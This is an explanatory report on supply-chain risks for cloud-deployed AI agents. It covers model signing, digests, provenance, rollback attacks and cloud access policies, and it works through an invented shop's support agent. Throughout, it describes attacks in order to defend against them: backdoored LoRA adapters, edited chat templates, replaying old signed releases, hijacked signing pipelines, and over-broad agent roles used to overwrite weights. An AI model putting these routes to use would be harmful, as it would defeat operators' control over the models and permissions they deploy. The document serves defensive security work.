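# Cloud deployment risks for AI agents: unsigned releases, poor access management and malicious model updates

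## How an AI agent is assembled, updated and given permissions in the cloud

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as running code or calling cloud services. As *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines the term, an agent also keeps state between turns and follows multi-step plans. Many companies run their agents in the cloud, on servers rented from a provider. These agents are assembled from several suppliers' files: a model, the software around it, the tools and the settings that connect them. Engineers call any file or bundle that someone releases and deploys an artifact. Changing almost any of an agent's artifacts can change what the agent does.

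Code signing and access governance address that risk. Code signing lets a company check who vouched for an artifact and whether anyone has altered it since. Access governance determines who may change an artifact and what the agent may access once it runs.

### The parts of an agent

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. The 16-bit weights of a model with 70 billion parameters fill about 140 gigabytes. A company that runs its own model usually starts from weights that an AI lab has published and may train them further. It gets them from a registry, a service that stores artifacts and hands them out by name. Hugging Face is the best-known registry for models, as PyPI is for Python packages and npm for JavaScript. (A company that calls a lab's hosted model instead never holds the weights, and the lab decides when they change.)

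A downloaded model can contain code as well as weights. Older weight files use Python's pickle format, which can run code as it loads, and Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends safetensors, a safer format. Some models also come with their own Python code, which the Hugging Face library runs if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting.

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that fits a base model to a particular job. The common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The open-source model server vLLM can load adapters from a local folder, a storage bucket or Hugging Face while it is running, and one request can replace an adapter with new weights under the same name. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* warns that loading at runtime should be used only in an isolated, fully trusted environment. Even a small adapter can carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has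 trained or inserted into a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. Hepburn (2026), in *LoRA backdoor threat*, describes a 35-megabyte adapter that turns a trusted 70-billion-parameter model, four thousand times its size, into a covert channel for stealing data. The article was written for Red Hat, a software company that sells products against this threat.

Models also come with a chat template. The software receives a conversation as a list of messages from the system, the user and the assistant. The template turns this list into the single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, that a language model reads and continues, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. It is a short text written in Jinja, a templating language that allows Python-like code. Someone who edits the template can therefore change what the model reads in every conversation without changing the weights.

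The framework is the code around the model that passes messages back and forth, keeps the agent's memory and runs its tool calls. Open-source projects publish frameworks as packages, and each package brings in others it depends on. The tools are ordinary programs, which many agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under this standard, a tool server advertises each tool's name, plain-language description and accepted inputs. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model treats the description as trusted context. Whoever writes the description therefore has some control over the agent.

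A skill is a newer kind of part that bundles a file of written instructions with optional scripts, a setup script and lists of dependencies. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced the format and that public registries such as ClawHub and skills.sh now distribute third-party skills. The model reads the instruction file each time it uses the skill, and the scripts run with the user's privileges. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that skill authors publish without the automated checks and lock files found in older package ecosystems. A lock file fixes the exact version of every dependency.

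The company that operates the agent supplies the rest. It writes the configuration, which contains the standing instructions to the model, the list of permitted tools and the addresses of databases. It also builds the container image, a ready-to-run bundle of the application and its software dependencies.

In a survey, Chu does not assume that outside suppliers of packages and models can be trusted, but finds that agent systems treat any installed tools, packages and models as benign.

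### An invented example: the support agent

In this invented example, an online shop runs a customer-support agent that answers questions about orders and issues refunds. The agent runs on Kubernetes, open-source software that starts containers across many machines and adds copies of them when demand rises.

| Part | Supplier | Name in the deployment | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
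| Weights | An AI lab; the shop trained them further | Folder "current" in a storage bucket | When a new copy of the agent starts |
| Refund-policy adapter | The shop's data team | Folder "refunds" in the same bucket | At once, through a load request |
| Chat template | The AI lab | File beside the weights | With the weights |
| Framework | An open-source project on PyPI | Package name, newest version | At the next image build |
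| Order and refund tools | The shop's developers | Address of an MCP server | When the developers update the server |
| Parcel-tracking skill | An outside author | Name in a public skill registry | At the next image build |
| Configuration | The shop's operations team | File in the shop's code repository | At the next deployment |
| Container image | The shop's build pipeline | Tag "stable" | When a copy starts on a machine that does not yet hold the image |

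The agent also needs permissions. It acts in the cloud under a workload identity, which is an account or role used by a program rather than a person. This agent's identity is a role, or named set of permissions, called "support-agent". The agent needs to read the model files, look up orders and issue refunds. Least privilege means giving each identity only the permissions its task needs, so the role should allow nothing else. But the engineer who set it up was in a hurry and granted full access to the bucket, including the right to overwrite files.

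To use its role, the agent asks the cloud provider for a short-lived token, a credential that expires after a set time, such as an hour. A thief who copies the token can use it only until it expires, whereas a password in a settings file works until someone changes it. Package registries such as PyPI apply the same idea through trusted publishing. The registry issues a short-lived token to a named build pipeline, so the project doesn't have to store an upload password or key.

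### From source code to running agent

Suppose the framework's maintainers fix a bug. They commit new source code, which then goes through their build pipeline, the automated system that turns source code or training output into a released artifact. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way to users, describes the build as a sequence of steps. A trigger starts the build with a few parameters. The build platform fetches the first dependencies and sets up an environment. The project's own build steps then run in that environment and sometimes fetch more software. When the build is finished, the pipeline uploads the resulting package to PyPI.

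The shop's pipeline later looks up the framework by name on PyPI, installs the newest version, packs it into a container image and pushes the image to the shop's private registry. Kubernetes pulls the image and starts a container from it. The fix takes effect once Python loads the framework into memory.

Model weights are usually delivered separately from the container image. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes how this works in KServe, a widely deployed system for serving models on Kubernetes. The image omits the weights because they are large, come from a different team and change on a different schedule. A helper container downloads them from a bucket or model registry, then exits before the model server starts. Operators can use admission control, a Kubernetes check on new workloads, to refuse any container image that lacks a valid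 signature. But the helper downloads the weights after that check has finished, and by default nothing compares the downloaded bytes with what the operator expected.

For every download on these routes, a service looks up a name and returns bytes. This is a problem when the name is a mutable reference, which someone can later point at different bytes. Container tags, such as "latest", are mutable references. According to Kubernetes' *Images*, a container image with no tag counts as "latest", and Kubernetes by default looks up that tag again each time it launches a container. With any other tag, Kubernetes by default reuses a copy already on the machine. So if someone moves the shop's "stable" tag, machines that hold the old image keep running the old code while new machines run the new code.

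The files behind a name in a model registry can also change. Bandit, a program that checks Python code for security mistakes, flags a Hugging Face download that specifies only the branch "main" or the tag "v1.0.0", because an attacker could replace the files behind either name (*B615*). Specifying a commit prevents this because it identifies one fixed state of the files. Version labels are a poor substitute. Yang and colleagues found that AI projects mix build numbers, development snapshots and rolling "latest" tags, which security scanners that compare version numbers misread.

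At the invented shop, two copies of the support agent start on Monday and load the weights in the "current" folder. On Tuesday someone overwrites the folder, with no visible effect. On Wednesday a sale brings in more customers, so Kubernetes starts a third copy, which downloads Tuesday's files. Some customers now talk to a different model from the rest, although nobody has deployed anything and the deployment's specification hasn't changed.

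In Kliukovkin's benchmark, each new copy of a 140-gigabyte model downloaded all its files again from object storage, which took a median of 40.7 minutes. Kliukovkin also packaged the same files as a container image and mounted it through a recent Kubernetes feature. A new copy then started in 11.7 seconds on a machine that already held the image, though the first download took about twice as long as from object storage. For security, the more important change is that an operator can refer to a packaged model by its digest.

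### Digests, signatures and provenance

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from an artifact's bytes. It changes if any byte changes. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whether the artifact is a two-page template or 140 gigabytes of weights. A reference that contains a digest is pinned. If the shop had pinned Monday's weights and the helper container had checked the pin, Wednesday's copy would not have started. Kliukovkin has proposed such a check to the KServe project and found that computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time of the larger models.

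Pinning an artifact to its digest adds work to every release, because the digest doesn't exist until the artifact does, and a person or script must then add it to the specification. Checking the name once at admission doesn't remove the need for pinning, because the artifact is downloaded later and the name can point to a different one by then.

A digest also does not show who chose those bytes. A signature is a cryptographic statement that the holder of a given key or identity vouched for a given digest. For example, the AI lab signs the digest of its weights, and the shop uses the lab's public key to confirm that the signature is genuine. A provenance attestation is a signed record of how and where someone built or published an artifact. An attestation for the framework might record that version 2.4 came from a certain commit in the project's public repository, through the project's usual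 pipeline.

### Three weaknesses, and how each leads to the others

A release is unsigned if it has no trustworthy signature, and unverified if it has a signature but nothing checks it before the agent loads the artifact. The support agent is equally exposed in both cases, because it will run a tampered framework just as it would a genuine one.

The most common form of poor access management is giving an identity more access than its task needs. The identity may belong to an employee, a build pipeline or the agent itself. The "support-agent" role was an example as soon as the engineer created it, even if no one ever abuses it.

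An unauthorised model update is a change to a model's weights, adapter, template or loading code that reaches the running agent without approval from whoever is responsible for the agent. It can be an accident, as when a colleague copies a test model into the wrong folder. It is a malicious model update if it makes the model act in an attacker's interest.

An attacker who has one of these can often get the others. For example, code in a tampered framework package runs inside the support agent, under the agent's role, and can request tokens from the cloud provider just as the agent does. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that two tampered releases of the framework contained code that attempted this. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told the outlet that a build system able to request new tokens "is itself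 a credential".

Because the hurried engineer gave the agent's role write access, the attacker can use that role to overwrite the weights in "current". Every copy of the agent started after that loads the replacement. The shop may find the bad package, remove it and rebuild its image, and still be running the attacker's model.

An attacker who controls an agent's model can also use the agent's permissions without stealing a password, because the agent already holds a role and will carry out the tool calls that the model chooses, including refunds in the shop's case. If the replacement model files contain a pickle or custom loading code, the attacker may also be able to run programs under that role. An identity that can upload to a registry or a download bucket can then be used to publish a bad release for other people's agents. SLSA's list of known attacks includes the Codecov attack, in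 which someone used leaked credentials to put a malicious file in a bucket that Codecov users downloaded from.

Signatures and access controls depend on each other. In theory, a company could do without signatures by arranging permissions so that only the official pipeline can release anything. SLSA describes such arrangements as almost impossible to get right and keep right, because people grant too much access, make mistakes, and nearly always end up on the access lists themselves. Attestations give some protection when that happens, since a person with accidental access to the storage bucket still cannot produce the record that a verifier expects. But Kliukovkin's design for checking models assumes that no attacker can edit the deployment's specification. An attacker who can edit it can replace the expected digest with that of the tampered weights.

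## Signing code and models: how it works and what it proves

A company that pins a model to its digest must first get the correct digest from someone, and a signature lets the company check who that is. Software signing dates back to at least 1996, when Microsoft announced it for programs downloaded through its web browser (Kalu and Davis, 2025, *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*). Models needed a new procedure because a model is a folder of files, some of them very large.

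### From files to a signed manifest

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if a publisher signs each file separately, users could mix and match signed files. They might combine the weights from one release with the chat template from another, and every signature would still be valid. Signing the whole model as one block prevents this, but then changing even a small settings file means signing and checking everything again.

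Model signing therefore uses a manifest, which is a list of each file's path and digest, and puts one signature on the list. The procedure has five steps:

1. The publisher's program computes a digest for every file in the model folder.
2. It writes the paths and digests into a manifest, in a fixed format so that the same files always produce the same text.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the manifest and signature together in a separate file, which travels with the model.
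4. The user's program checks that the signature on the manifest is genuine and that it comes from someone the user's policy allows.
5. It recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the manifest.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers a free library that does all this. Employees of Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work and released version 1.0 on 4 April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) recommend in the announcement, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, that a model's signature be checked when a hub receives it, when a company picks it for an application, and when a developer builds another model from it. The library normally makes one manifest entry per file. It can also split large files into 1-gigabyte pieces and hash them in parallel, which would give about 140 entries for 140 gigabytes of weights.

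In June 2025 OpenSSF turned the library's signature format into a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), so that other tools could use it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes a format that covers weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as one unit. Publishers can sign with a bare key, with a certificate from their company, or through Sigstore, an open-source signing service that removes the need to manage keys.

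### The acceptance rule

An operator should accept a model exactly when this condition holds:

Accept ⇔ Valid(σ, M, s) ∧ s ∈ T ∧ M = { (p, H(F(p))) : p ∈ paths(F), p ∉ I }

M is the manifest, σ is the signature and s is the signer's identity. T is the set of identities the operator trusts to release this model. F is the folder on disk, F(p) is the content of the file at path p, and H is the hash function. I is the set of paths the check ignores, and ∧ means "and". The check passes only if the signature is genuine, the operator trusts the signer for this model, and a manifest newly computed from the files on disk matches the signed one.

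Suppose the AI lab that supplies the invented shop signs a model that consists of three files. The digests below are also invented, and shortened to four characters.

| File | Signed manifest | Intact copy | One byte changed | One file added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| config.json | 04ba | 04ba | 04ba | 04ba |
| chat_template.jinja | e93f | e93f | 51d8 | e93f |
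| adapter.safetensors | – | – | – | b26a |
| Result | | Accept | Reject | Reject |

In the "one byte changed" column, an attacker with write access to the shop's bucket has altered one character of the chat template. The template's digest is now 51d8, so the fresh manifest differs from the signed one. If the attacker also wrote 51d8 into the signed manifest, the lab's signature would no longer match it. The attacker could then sign the edited manifest with their own key. That signature would be valid, so a shop that accepted any valid signature would run the model, and only the condition s ∈ T would stop it from loading.

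In the last column the attacker has left the lab's files alone and added an adapter. Suppose that the shop's model server loads any adapter it finds in the folder. The fresh manifest has four entries and the signed one has three, so the rule rejects the folder. But a laxer program might go down the signed manifest and check only the files it lists:

for every (p, d) in M: H(F(p)) = d

All three digests match, so this program would accept the folder, and the server would load the attacker's adapter.

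The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, published signing guidance in September 2025. *Signing ML Artifacts* lists as an advantage of manifests that users can verify only the files they need, for instance when a hub offers one model in several formats. This is safe only if the server cannot load any other files from the folder. IBM, which signs some of its models, tells users to make sure before verifying that nobody has added, removed or modified a file in their copy.

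The OpenSSF library compares whole manifests. Red Hat used it to sign the folder of a small IBM model, then deleted the model's configuration file, and verification failed with a "signature mismatch" error. According to the library's documentation (Sigstore's *model_signing*), hashing and signing have default settings but verification has none, so operators have to specify how they will verify and whom they trust.

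They should also keep the ignored set I small, because anyone can add or change a file in it without making the check fail. By default, the library ignores only the housekeeping files of the version-control system Git, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*. It also refuses folders that contain symbolic links, which point to files stored elsewhere.

### Signing without a long-lived key

In older signing systems, a developer keeps a private key for years, and a thief who copies it can sign anything in the developer's name. These keys are also tedious to manage. PyPI withdrew support for one such system, PGP, in 2023. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports that few developers had used it and that users couldn't verify many of the signatures.

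With Sigstore, a program uses each signing key only once. When an engineer at the AI lab wants to sign a release, the signing program creates a new pair of keys. The engineer logs in with an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives an identity token, a short message in which the provider vouches for the engineer's account. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, and proves that it holds the matching private key. Fulcio returns a certificate that ties the public key to the engineer's identity and is typically valid for 10 minutes. The program signs the manifest, records the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's public log, and no longer needs the private key. A build pipeline can do the same with a token for its own workload identity, and the certificate then names the pipeline.

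Rekor returns proof that it has stored the entry. Its log is a Merkle tree, built by hashing the entries' digests in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single root digest represents the whole log. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, Rekor supplies only the neighbouring digest at each level, or about 20 digests for a log of a million entries. Most users will download the model after the certificate has expired. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* notes that they can still verify the signature, because the log entry shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

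The log is meant to expose misuse after it happens. Meiklejohn and colleagues doubt that technical measures can prevent attacks on models, since many begin with a leaked password or a user who trusts the wrong name. They take inspiration from Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of website certificates that engineers created after the 2011 hack of the certificate authority DigiNotar. These logs let a website's owner notice a certificate that nobody there requested, though an entry doesn't guarantee that the certificate is good. Similarly, an AI lab can watch Rekor for models signed in its name. The log also makes it harder for a hub to serve one customer a special version, because every user can check that their version matches everyone else's.

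This works only if publishers watch the log. Otherwise an attacker who has taken over an engineer's login can sign a model, and the lab's customers will accept it until somebody notices.

### When to sign and what to claim

CoSAI advises publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. Signing again at publication is also worthwhile. Users should verify the signature right after downloading the model and ideally again just before loading it into memory. At the invented shop, the helper container that fetches the weights could do the first check and the model server could do the second.

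Operators have to arrange signature checks themselves. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, but Kliukovkin found that signature enforcement is still manual at the serving end. The closest thing to an automatic check is a Kubernetes add-on from the Sigstore project. It inserts a verifying container into workloads the operator has labelled, so unlabelled workloads are not checked.

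CoSAI also wants signatures to cover more than digests. A publisher can sign an integrity claim ("this model has this digest"), a provenance claim ("this process made it from these inputs") or a claim about a property, such as a benchmark score. The signature shows who made each claim, and users decide whether to believe the signer. If a claim proves false, they know whom to stop trusting. CoSAI expects companies to start with integrity claims and then link signatures into chains. For example, the shop would verify the lab's signature, train the model further, and sign the result with a record of the original model. Later, software could check such records against the company's rules before every deployment.

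### Provenance and the SLSA build levels

A plain signature on the support agent's framework would not show that the package came from the project's public source code, since a maintainer might have signed a file built on an infected laptop. A provenance attestation describes how the package was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA attestation records the builder's identity, the build instructions and parameters, environment variables and the digests of dependencies. A user can then require that the package came from the expected repository through the expected pipeline.

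Whether that record can be trusted depends on the build platform. SLSA's Build Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. At Level 2, a hosted platform runs the build and authenticates the record. According to a SLSA blog post about an attack on npm packages (SLSA, 2026), npm's package attestations reach Level 2. They stop an attacker who registers an impostor package, because the attacker can't produce provenance from the genuine project's repository.

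Unlike Level 2, Level 3 requires the platform to keep builds isolated from each other. No build may plant false entries in a cache that another build uses, alter the environment of a later build, or reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance. According to SLSA, a user at Level 2 trusts every developer who can influence the pipeline, while a user at Level 3 trusts the platform. Projects on GitHub reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so their users still have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

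### What follows from a valid signature

If the shop's model satisfies the acceptance rule, the digests of the files on disk match those in the signed manifest. The files are therefore unchanged, as long as nobody can find two files with the same SHA-256 digest. Whoever signed the manifest also controlled the identity s when signing it. A valid signature doesn't prove what the files do, or how or when the publisher made them, because the rule doesn't cover any of these.

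| Question | Does a valid signature settle it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Are the listed files unchanged since signing? | Yes | |
| Whose identity vouched for them? | Yes | |
| Is the content harmless? | No. A publisher can sign a backdoored model, knowingly or not | Testing the model, scanning its code |
| Was the pipeline free of attackers? | No. Attackers inside it can use its identity | Isolated builds, independent rebuilds |
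| Is this the newest version? | No. Old signatures stay valid | A signed, expiring record of the current version |
| Are files outside the manifest safe? | No | Signing the whole folder and rejecting extra files |
| Is a converted copy faithful to the original? | No. Conversion changes the bytes | Repeating the conversion and comparing the results |
| Which registry supplied the copy? | No | A separate signature from the registry |

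For an agent, it matters most whether the signed content is harmless, and Meiklejohn and colleagues say that a signature does not show what a model does. They propose a partial remedy for training data. A publisher computes one digest from all the items in the training set and publishes it as a commitment to that set. The publisher can later prove that a given item was or was not in the set without revealing the rest. Preparing the commitment for 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds to make or check. A customer who knew of a poisoned document could ask the publisher to prove that it was not in the set. However, a dishonest publisher could commit to one dataset and train on another, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

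Leaving files out of the manifest creates a practical weakness. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) evaluated an attack on a common arrangement in which the publisher signs the weights or the container image but not the templates and metadata. Someone can then edit a template without invalidating any signature. Signing the complete bundle and verifying it when the model runs would stop the attack, but the paper found that this is rare on open model hubs, where people treat templates as code they are free to change.

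Many operators quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. This conversion changes the file, so the lab's signature no longer matches it. Whoever converted the model can sign the new file, but that signature shows only who did the conversion. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this gap.

Sigstore's log also does not record which registry distributed an artifact. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) observes that a publisher who uploads one signed package to two registries produces identical signatures for both. A company therefore cannot use the signature alone to ensure that packages come only from its private registry.

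### Old releases with valid signatures

Suppose the lab releases version 3 of its model, discovers a backdoor in it, and releases version 4. An attacker who can write to the shop's bucket puts version 3 back, along with its original manifest and signature. Version 3 still satisfies the acceptance rule, so the shop runs the backdoored model. This is a rollback attack. The Update Framework's *Security* lists related attacks. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps serving the files a client already has, which prevents the client from detecting updates. In a mix-and-match attack, the client receives files that never existed together in the repository.

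The Update Framework, or TUF, is an open specification for software updaters that dates from 2009. It adds signed metadata about the whole repository, and divides the signing among four roles with their own keys:

- Root names the keys that clients should trust for the other roles. Its own keys should stay offline.
- Targets signs a list of the available files with their digests and sizes. It can delegate part of this job to others, such as individual projects.
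- Snapshot signs a list of the current version number of every targets list.
- Timestamp signs the digest of the current snapshot, again and again, with a short expiry.

An updater starts with the timestamp, which leads to the snapshot, then the targets list and finally the file. It rejects anything older than what it has already seen. If the shop's updater has seen the targets list for version 4, an attacker cannot make it go back to the list for version 3. An attacker can still prevent an update by blocking the connection, but the updater can detect a problem when the timestamp expires. To return to an earlier release, the lab signs a new, higher-numbered list that points to the old files.

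Containers make this harder because each new copy of the support agent starts with no record of earlier versions, so it cannot detect that version 3 is old. Its only protection is the timestamp's expiry date, and an attacker can replay an old timestamp until then. The shop could store the last version number where all copies can read it but the agent's role can't change it. It could also pin the exact digest in the deployment specification. The OpenSSF signature format lists files and digests but does not record which release is current, so companies that rely on it need one of these additions.

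TUF also limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. The timestamp key has to be online because an automated process uses it constantly, but that key cannot approve new files. The more powerful roles can require several signatures, such as three out of five. If a thief obtains enough root keys to meet that threshold, the specification advises operators to assume that the affected machines already have malware on them.

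### The case for signing

Registries have tightened their security with stronger logins and audit logs. A company that trusts the registry might settle for a checksum, a digest that the registry itself supplies. Kalu and Davis concede that a signature can be redundant for someone who downloads directly from a well-protected registry, but their main point is that the registry's protections no longer apply once the artifact leaves it.

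One way to decide whether a file needs signing is to count the parties involved. When a developer hands a file to a trusted partner, there are only two, and signing is optional. A registry adds a third, and a mirror, company cache or delivery network brings the total to at least four. By this approach, signing is important at that point because any of these parties might alter the file. A checksum from the same source is little help, since whoever replaces the file can replace the checksum too.

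Once the invented shop has copied the lab's weights into its own bucket, which the agent's role can overwrite, Hugging Face's login rules no longer protect them. The shop could still use the lab's signature to check the files it hasn't trained further. For the rest, it would need to sign its own version with an identity that the agent's role cannot use.

Registries can also fail. Kalu and Davis cite a 2013 break-in at RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, and a 2016 bug there that could have let someone replace certain packages. Their position paper doesn't measure how often attackers tamper with mirrors or caches.

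Meiklejohn and colleagues argue for signing models in particular. Users have to trust the author to describe a model honestly, and a hub or a malicious insider could easily swap the files. They also cite 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which attackers could have used to upload models under other people's names. If users demanded signatures, a thief with an upload token would also need control of the signing identity. The paper also suggests letting a hub act as the identity provider, to make signing effortless. This might weaken the protection, because a thief who took over a publisher's hub account might then be able to sign as well as upload.

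The paper also responds to three objections. The first is that any workable defence would add too much overhead, and the paper answers with measurements in which nearly all the time went into hashing. The second is that the tools are still changing too fast, so it proposes that hubs adopt signing first, which wouldn't require frameworks to change. The third is that other risks are more urgent. Here the paper can cite attacks that have already happened, but signing wouldn't stop several of them, such as models uploaded under names that resemble a famous lab's, unless users knew which identity to expect. CoSAI's stronger claim, that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a distributor altering a model, is true only for users who verify every file they load against the right name.

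### Signing through a hijacked pipeline

Critics of signing object that attackers can abuse a pipeline that signs releases automatically. Malicious code running inside the pipeline can take its identity token, obtain a real certificate from Sigstore and publish a package with real attestations, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a long-lived key or forge anything. Attackers did this in May 2026 to packages from TanStack, a project that makes JavaScript libraries. Users who verified the attestations would have found the right repository, workflow and build platform.

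SLSA's maintainers accept most of this. They say the attestations were accurate but the build was compromised, and a check for the expected builder would have passed. In SLSA's defence, they say the platform met only Level 2. The attackers got in through a shared cache, which Level 3 forbids, so a Level 3 platform would have blocked that route.

That reply is convincing for the route the attackers took, but not for every hijacked pipeline. SLSA acknowledges that an attacker with full control of the code inside a trusted builder can still produce provenance that passes every check, and it recommends gathering evidence from outside the pipeline. Source attestations can record whether someone reviewed each change, which helps if an attacker slips a change into the repository. They would have helped less at TanStack, where the malicious code entered through the cache. An alert on packages published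 by failed build runs would have caught that attack within minutes.

Independent rebuilders offer stronger evidence because they build the same source on their own machines, where a poisoned cache at the original project does not affect them. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always yields the same bytes, any difference between the two results reveals tampering. Rebuilding is practical for a framework package, which might take minutes to build, but hardly for model weights, because repeating a training run costs about as much as the original and rarely gives identical bytes.

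SLSA's build levels also do not assess whether a workflow's triggers are safe or its permissions too broad. The attackers got in through such a mistake, a TanStack workflow that ran outside contributors' code with the project's own privileges. Whether a pipeline's signature can be trusted therefore depends on the rules about who can run code in that pipeline.

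## Access governance: who may change an agent and what it may reach

Cloud customers control who can run a pipeline or overwrite a model by writing policies, which are short documents listing the actions an identity may take on a resource. The provider checks these policies whenever a person or program makes a request, so an attacker who wants to change an agent needs an identity whose policies permit the change.

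### How a cloud provider decides on a request

Amazon Web Services, or AWS, refuses every request by default. It accepts one only if a policy explicitly allows it, and an explicit denial overrides any permission. Other providers' rules differ in detail. For a request within a single AWS account, the rule is roughly:

Accept ⇔ (I ∨ R) ∧ L ∧ ¬D

I is true if a policy on the identity allows the action, and R is true if a policy on the resource does. L is true if the action falls within the limits the company has set for all its accounts. D is true if any policy denies the action. The symbol ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

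AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that an identity's permissions are the union of what its own policies and the resource's policies grant. Suppose the example shop limits the "support-agent" role to reading the bucket. If the bucket's policy lets every identity in the account write to it, the agent can still overwrite the weights. A safer bucket policy would explicitly deny write access to everyone except the release pipeline, which would protect the weights even if an engineer later broadened the agent's role.

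AWS also lets administrators put a permissions boundary on a role to cap what the role's own policies can grant. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* calls this a ceiling that holds even if someone edits those policies. But under AWS's evaluation rules, a resource policy can grant some types of identity a permission that the boundary doesn't include, so a company that relies on boundaries should check its resource policies too.

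An identity can also assume another role by exchanging its own token for one with that role's permissions. Each role has a trust policy that lists who may assume it. A caller that the trust policy doesn't allow can't assume the role, even if another policy permits it. Administrators can add conditions to policies, for example that a request must come from the company's own network or arrive within certain hours. These conditions make a stolen token less useful without changing what the role can do in normal use.

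### Reach

An identity's reach is everything it can read or change, either directly or by assuming further roles. Let P(i) be the permissions that identity i holds directly, and let i → j mean that i can obtain a token for role j. Then:

Reach(i) = P(i) ∪ P(j₁) ∪ P(j₂) ∪ …

where j₁, j₂ and so on are all the roles that i can get to through one or more arrows.

Some routes to access are easy to miss. An engineer who can start a container under a role can effectively assume that role, because the container can run any program with the role's permissions. An outsider who can get code into a pipeline can likewise use the pipeline's permissions. An identity that can edit policies can give itself new permissions, so it may be able to reach everything in the account.

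Permissions can also be more dangerous together than separately. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk, but together they let the agent combine data across systems and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Microsoft recommends tools that analyse an agent's combined permissions, because reviewing one role at a time would miss this risk.

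### The condition for an unauthorised update

To replace part of an agent without approval, an attacker must hold an identity, stolen or their own, whose reach includes at least one of these abilities:

- Write the artifact, for example by overwriting the weights in "current".
- Repoint its reference, for example by moving the "stable" tag to another image.
- Trigger the signing pipeline on files or code that the attacker chose.
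- Alter the verification policy, such as the list of trusted signers or the expected digest.

The identity that can change an agent may belong to a supplier. An attacker who takes over the AI lab's release account can change the shop's model without entering the shop's cloud account.

At present nothing checks the shop's model weights, so an attacker who can either write the files or repoint the name can load a malicious model. If the model server required a valid signature from the right signer, the same attacker could still restore an old signed release or stop the agent from starting, but would also need control of the signing pipeline or the verification policy to load a new malicious model. The attacker would then need two abilities instead of one, unless a single identity has both. Many pipelines publish whatever they sign, and anyone who controls such a pipeline has both.

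Suppose the shop has a role called "releaser" that can push container images and request signatures for new releases. Its trust policy accepts any identity in the shop's account, and the hurried engineer allowed "support-agent" to assume other roles. The support agent's careless role therefore lets it assume "releaser" and do both. The verification policy belongs in the deployment specification, which only the operations team can edit.

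| | Broad role, directly | Broad role, including "releaser" | Narrow role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read model files, look up orders, issue refunds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overwrite weights, adapter and chat template | Yes | Yes | No |
| Move the "stable" image tag | No | Yes | No |
| Get a release signed | No | Yes | No |
| Alter the verification policy | No | No | No |
| Parts of the agent it can change, out of eight | 3 | 6 | 0 |

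The broad role can directly change the three parts stored in the bucket. Because of a loose trust policy, it can also use "releaser" to replace the container image, including the framework and the parcel-tracking skill inside. This raises the number of parts it can change from three to six, leaving only the order and refund tools and the configuration out of reach. The engineer who set up the agent may never have seen the trust policy.

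The narrow role can't change any part of the agent, but it can issue refunds, so someone who tricks the agent with a message could still steal money. To reduce that loss, the shop would need a limit in the refund tool itself, such as a maximum amount per customer.

### Separate identities for building, approving and running

A company can separate the abilities to create, approve and read model artifacts by using at least three identities. The build pipeline can create new artifacts but not approve them. The person who approves a release can't write artifacts, and the running agent can only read them. An attacker then needs both the pipeline's and the approver's identities to release a malicious model.

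Microsoft recommends building roles around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, instead of around teams. It also describes how these roles tend to broaden. A team gives its agent a read-only role, later decides that the agent should fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than it meant to because redesigning the role would take time. AWS warns against responding to an agent's access errors by adding permissions without asking why the agent made the request. This could be dangerous because a refused request may be the first sign that someone has hijacked the agent.

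At run time, an agent rarely needs more than read access to model storage. *Agentic AI’s Shadow Pipeline*, by the security company TrendAI, reports that one token embedded in an application gave read and write access to storage holding model weights, software and container images. A read-only token would still have exposed the files, but nobody could have used it to replace them.

Anyone who can send the load request for the refund-policy adapter may be able to change the model by pointing the model server at a different folder, even if the bucket is read-only. The shop should restrict who can send that request as tightly as it restricts write access to the bucket.

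### Trust conditions and approval before release

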